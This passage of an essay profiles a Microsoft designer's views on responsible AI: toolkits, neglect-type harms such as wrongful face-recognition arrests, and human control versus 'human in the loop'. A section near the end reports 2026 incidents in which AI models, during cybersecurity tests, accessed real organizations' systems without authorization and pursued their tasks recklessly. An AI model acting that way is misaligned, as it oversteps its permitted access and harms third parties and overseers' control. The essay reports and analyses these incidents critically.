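*Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) identifies 24 dimensions on which an organization can be more or less advanced, based on interviews and focus groups with more than 90 specialists and practitioners. Vorvoreanu told Arora that when the team asked data scientists about fairness, some wanted to talk first about culture, collaboration and support from leaders. She concluded that a grassroots effort can't last unless leaders pay for it. She also complained that companies call in UX people late, to choose a shade of blue for something data scientists have already built. A designer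 brought in that late can't take part in Kikin-Gil's first step.

Research from outside Microsoft is less encouraging about toolkits, the cards, worksheets and software meant to help teams apply ethical principles. In *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) started with more than 60 toolkits and narrowed the list to 21 that were for technical practitioners and did not come from regulators. Only six of the 21 showed signs of recent use, judging by search rankings, practitioners' lists of resources and community activity. Those are rough measures, and a company could use a toolkit internally without leaving these traces. Still, teams probably use far fewer toolkits than have been published.

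Sadek and colleagues then ran workshops in which 17 early-career AI researchers tried two toolkits. Worked examples and open-ended questions helped the participants understand the values involved and think about how to apply them. But 16 of the 17 were students, and none was making a real product decision with a deadline. Two of the four authors also worked at Nokia Bell Labs, and one of the toolkits was Nokia's. They summarize an earlier review of 27 toolkits, which found that many encourage teams to involve the people a product affects but offer little help in finding them. In the Brockell example, a team would know that it should consult bereaved parents but not how to find them.

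Shari Benko, a designer outside Microsoft, also had trouble with the length of the list. In her conference talk *How to Design for AI Driven User Experiences*, she praised the 18 guidelines for bringing 20 years of research together, but found them hard to recall on the spot and reworded them to explain them to colleagues. Her own version still has 16 items, and she noticed while presenting it that several overlapped. She is one practitioner, but Kikin-Gil's team had the same difficulty with its own company's list. A shorter list is easier to use in a review but less detailed. For example, "keep users in control" doesn't specify that a button should stop all baby advertisements and not just one.

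### When responsibility costs money

None of these steps settles what to do when the responsible choice is expensive. An audience member at the 2025 panel asked about a path that seems ethical but conflicts with shareholder value. Kemery replied that she has it easier than most because SAP is based in the European Union and has to meet the standards of the EU's AI law. Kikin-Gil said she couldn't give specific examples, but that when her colleagues see a problem they are "definitely poking into" it. She then talked about expecting mistakes and having a plan B, and admitted that this was "not a direct response, but it's the best I can do".

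Kikin-Gil gives no example of her process stopping a profitable product. That doesn't mean companies always choose profit over ethics, since employees of large companies can rarely discuss such disputes in public. The withdrawn emotion service comes closest, but that example is Vorvoreanu's, and she doesn't say how much money was at stake. Kikin-Gil's commercial argument, that consumers trust companies which use AI ethically, doesn't help with the hard cases, where ethics and profit conflict.

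Microsoft's treatment of its Ethics & Society team is a reason for doubt. The team's head had argued, much as Kikin-Gil does, that ethics is a design problem. In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had dismissed the whole team as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company. The team had already shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to about seven. One former member told Platformer that product teams often couldn't see how the company's principles applied to them, and that the ethics team's job had been to show them. Microsoft replied that it remained committed to responsible AI and had spent six years adding people to work on it in product teams and the Office of Responsible AI.

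That reply describes an arrangement Kikin-Gil also favours, in which the people who build the products are responsible. It may work better than a small team of specialists whom engineers can ignore. But "everyone is responsible" is also a convenient claim for a company that is cutting specialists, and a champion inside a product division answers to managers who want the product to ship. Her plan to make her own job unnecessary is safe only if the practice becomes routine before her job is cut.

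## Which harms worry her most, and what role does she want people to keep?

In July 2021, Kikin-Gil told the uxWaterloo meetup that she worried "we're going to die by neglect", as Pedro reports it, because harmful things were happening and nobody was looking at them and calling for them to stop. She was not concerned about robots out to kill people.

Neglect here means harm that nobody intends but that somebody could have found by looking. Besides the Brockell story, her examples were a wrongful arrest, self-driving cars and the Gender Shades study. The descriptions are Pedro's paraphrases, and two of them go beyond the research they seem to be based on.

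### The cases behind the worry

Pedro doesn't name the Michigan man whom police wrongly accused, but he is probably Robert Williams. Face recognition software matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifting suspect, and Detroit police arrested him. Officers later admitted that the computer had got it wrong, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023) that the ACLU, a civil liberties organization, filed on his behalf.

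But the software could only suggest a name, and the police treated that suggestion as grounds for an arrest. White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported that Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to change how its police use the technology. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), the goal is to end warrants that rest on an unsubstantiated face recognition lead. Police may still start from a match but must then look for other evidence. This remedy would help even if the software never improved, which fits Kikin-Gil's view that teams should look for harm in the whole product and its use.

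The city was slow to act. Williams sued in 2021, but the police chief announced stricter rules only in August 2023, after a woman eight months pregnant said police had wrongly charged her with carjacking. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* adds that police must now review their face recognition cases from 2017 to 2023, which is the kind of checking Kikin-Gil had in mind, though it comes up to seven years late.

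The evidence on self-driving cars is weaker. Pedro writes that the technology in some of them "doesn't recognize dark-skinned pedestrians". This claim probably comes from *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), which tested research models on street photographs and didn't test any cars. The models consistently scored 4 to 10 per cent lower on pedestrians with darker skin, and neither time of day nor obstructed views explained the gap. The score counts a pedestrian as found only if the model draws a box around them in nearly the right place, so a 5 per cent gap doesn't mean a car would miss 5 per cent more people.

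Wilson and colleagues also acknowledged that their result was uncertain. Their test images included only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians large enough to label, so the score for that group could be off by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than the gap between the two groups. Confirming a gap of 0.05 would take about 4,000 such pedestrians and 12,000 lighter-skinned ones. They still had some confidence in the pattern because it appeared in several models and in the larger set of training images.

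The study is still a good example of neglect. The training images showed about three and a half times as many lighter-skinned pedestrians as darker-skinned ones. Nobody had recorded skin tone, so a developer using the standard data could not have seen the gap without labelling the images first.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is stronger evidence, but it tested whether commercial software could tell a person's gender from a photo, which is a different task from the one Pedro describes, recognizing who someone is. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft, which employed Gebru, made one of the three products tested, so Kikin-Gil was citing research that found fault with her own company.

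An overall accuracy score can hide such a failure. Suppose a test set has 1,000 faces, of which 100 belong to darker-skinned women. If the software gets 35 of those and 9 of the other 900 wrong, it still scores nearly 96 per cent. Buolamwini and Gebru found that two standard collections of faces were 79.6 and 86.2 per cent lighter-skinned, so developers who tested on them had little chance of noticing the failure.

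Companies then worked to improve their algorithms, but Kikin-Gil said it was "not that simple". Pedro doesn't give her reason. One possible reason, suggested by the Williams case, is that police may trust a more accurate system more and so question its remaining false matches less.

### What the panels add on unequal harm

The SXSW panel in March 2021 was about compounded discrimination, which Gender Shades illustrates. The panel's description went beyond testing and called on designers to "challenge power structures" and fight systemic discrimination. SXSW says participants write such descriptions, so Kikin-Gil may have helped write this one, but it isn't a record of what she said.

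The same caution applies to the August 2020 panel, which was billed as covering more inclusive design. The reading list on the TEALEAVES page included Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, about mathematical models used to decide who gets a loan or a school place, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, about machines that might surpass human intelligence. The list therefore covered both of the worries that Kikin-Gil contrasted a year later, but it is unclear who chose the books.

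Her recorded remarks on unequal harm are brief. When an audience member asked the 2025 panel about gender bias, Kemery talked about recruiting diverse research participants and Danzico about evaluating the model. Kikin-Gil spoke in general terms about the impact assessment and layers of mitigation. Those methods could uncover bias only if the team compares results between groups, which she didn't mention.

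### When neglect and misbehaviour occur together

Kikin-Gil's contrast between killer robots and neglect made good sense in 2021, when most AI products sorted, matched or recommended things and people acted on the results. The contrast is harder to maintain for agents. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. A fourth case followed in September.

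Much of this was neglect. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and they were online. Anthropic found the first three cases only when it went back through its records. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an automated search of 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases.

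But the models also behaved badly. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. Anthropic also commissioned an independent investigation from METR, which evaluates AI systems.

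A separate incident makes it hard to blame the setup alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. In all these tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards used in the public versions, so the incidents don't show how often a released product would do the same.

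Kikin-Gil's advice to keep watching a system after its release would have helped here, and none of this amounts to killer robots. But the team now needs to watch for more kinds of harm. An impact assessment that covers only how people might misuse a product, or whom its errors might hurt, would miss an agent that breaks into someone else's computer because that helps it finish a task.

The incidents also make "no one is looking" a harder problem to fix. Reading 481 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 4,000 years of full-time work. AI systems will have to do most of the reading, and people will have to decide how far to trust what they find.

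### Techno hubris and slow food

By 2025 Kikin-Gil was also criticizing the industry's motives. On the Design Observer panel she described a "techno hubris" in which people feel they must build something because they want to be the first to do it. She was more forgiving of academic researchers, who are trying to discover new knowledge. She asked product makers what they would do with that knowledge, and what kind of future they wanted for themselves and their children.

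Neglect and hubris call for different remedies. Monitoring helps with neglect, because a team that overlooked a problem may fix it once somebody points it out. It doesn't help much with hubris, because a team determined to be first may know about the problem and release the product anyway.

She also said that the "magic" of AI is "built on a lot of exploitation". People gather, sort and label the data that models learn from, and she described their work as "barely acknowledged or barely compensated". She gave no figures and named no company, so her remark doesn't establish how widespread low pay is.

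Even a small research project can need a lot of this labour. To label skin tone in their training images, Wilson and colleagues sent 4,979 pictures of pedestrians to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected three answers for each, or almost 15,000 judgements about one feature. An impact assessment can easily leave these workers out, because they neither use the product nor are affected by its decisions. Underpaying them is also a decision about costs, so "neglect" is too mild a word for it.

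Kikin-Gil's response to the rush is to slow down. In the Institute of Design interview, she explained her comparison with slow food by saying that its followers treat food as something that helps them live better. She would like technology to do the same and bring people together. She said she understood the business pressures and was "not against AI at all", and she called her outlook "very cautious optimism, or maybe realism".

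Another guest on the episode, David McGaw of Google DeepMind, said that research into a new group of users used to take him two or three months and might now have to happen in a week. That leaves less chance of meeting the people a product might harm. AI can shorten some of the research, such as transcribing and summarizing interviews, but he worried about forming an opinion too quickly and starting to believe it.

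Kikin-Gil doesn't say who should slow down or by how much. She says the conversation is bigger than any one company or country, which is sensible because a company that waits alone may lose customers to a faster rival. But she proposes no agreement or law that would make every company wait, and she doesn't discuss what people would lose if a useful product arrived later. The food comparison is also limited, because diners can choose a slow restaurant but Williams had no say in whether Detroit's police used face recognition.

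Designers can be guilty of hubris too. Gorichanaz (2024), in *Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris*, criticizes a movement that wants designers to consider whole populations and ecosystems over the long term. His main target is the design writer Don Norman, and he doesn't mention Kikin-Gil, but she has used the term "humanity-centered design" in titles of her own. Gorichanaz finds four contradictions in the idea:

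- It aims to serve all of humanity, although people's needs differ from place to place.
- It promises sweeping change while recommending small steps.
- It gives weight to future generations, who are hypothetical, when people alive today have urgent problems.
- It calls for the participation of far more people, and other living things, than any project could consult.

Some of this applies to Kikin-Gil, especially when she calls designers "culture creators" who should take the long view for the next generations, since users did not appoint Microsoft's designers to shape their culture. Her working methods are much easier to defend. Gorichanaz recommends small improvements, shared patterns and regular checks for what has gone wrong, modeled on a 1970s plan for the University of Oregon's campus. Kikin-Gil's methods of planning for mistakes, reviewing each feature and collecting feedback are close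 to that. The Oregon plan is also a warning, because the university eventually set it aside for other priorities.

### In the loop or in control?

"Human in the loop", a standard phrase in responsible AI, means that a person reviews or approves what an AI system does. Kikin-Gil acknowledges that some regulations are connected to the phrase, but she thinks it is the wrong way to talk about people's role. To her, it sounds as if people should thank a "great AI" for keeping them informed while it does the important things. She wants humans to be in control and set the direction.

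She admits that this is partly semantics, but she has a real change in mind. At first she was excited by the centaur, half human and half horse, as a metaphor for a person and an AI working together. The person would be a curator who supplied the taste and intention, and the AI would do the rest. Then the technology improved and began to take over the enjoyable parts of people's jobs as well as the drudgery. In many products, she says, the person is left answering "yes, no, yes, no". She calls this "quality control", and thinks that a future in which people exist to catch AI's mistakes puts them "at the margins".

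This is mainly an argument about dignity, and it would hold even if people caught every mistake. Research on automation adds the practical objection that they probably won't. In *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025) apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation" to design. Companies automate a task because a machine does it better, then ask people to supervise the machine. The supervisors lose skill because they no longer do the task, and they grow less alert because the machine is usually right. When it fails, they have to take over while out of practice. In one case Shukla and colleagues cite, a flight crew used to automated settings didn't notice that their plane was 70 miles off course.

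Their own evidence about designers is weaker. They analysed more than 120 articles by UX practitioners, plus 62 Reddit posts and 1,575 comments. Most writers were optimistic that AI would take over repetitive work, though one complained that checking its output cancelled out the time it saved. These are opinions, some perhaps written by AI. It is reasonable to predict from other industries that designers will lose skills, but nobody measured whether they had.

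Kikin-Gil doesn't define control precisely, but her argument implies that it requires more than an approval step. People would have to choose the goal and the limits before the AI starts, see enough to judge its work, and be able to change or undo it. If Bainbridge was right, they would also need to keep doing some of the work themselves. In the Williams case, officers decided to pursue the match and somebody had to approve the warrant, but this human involvement didn't protect him.

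There is also a good case for delegating more. Kemery told the panel that companies should find out which parts of their work people are passionate about and automate the rest. She saw promise in teams of specialized agents, provided users can see which agents did what. Danzico said her designers can now build a complete advertising experience that once depended on several other people. She also hoped automation would let people see connections they had missed. Kikin-Gil liked that hope "as a vision", though Danzico said it was nowhere near reality.

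Shukla and colleagues give a reason to be careful about Kemery's division of labour. Handing over the dull tasks changes the rest of the job. A designer might gladly give up sketching rough layouts, but sketching also helps them think through the problem. Kikin-Gil's argument, though, is mostly about the person doing the work. A hospital under cyberattack may care more about how quickly someone isolates an infected computer than about whether an analyst found the decision fulfilling.

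Delegating some decisions to an AI can sometimes give a person more say over what happens. If a security agent proposes 200 actions a day, an analyst who spends 20 seconds approving or rejecting each one is busy for 67 minutes and has little time to think. She could instead let the agent disconnect any single office laptop, because she can easily reconnect it, but require it to ask before touching a server and forbid it from touching medical equipment. If that rule covers 190 of the actions, she can spend five minutes on each of the other ten and still have 17 minutes to check a sample of the 190.

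The arrangement depends on the agent staying within its limits, and the 2026 incidents are a reason not to rely on instructions alone. The analyst's team would also have to block the agent's access to the medical equipment and test the block.
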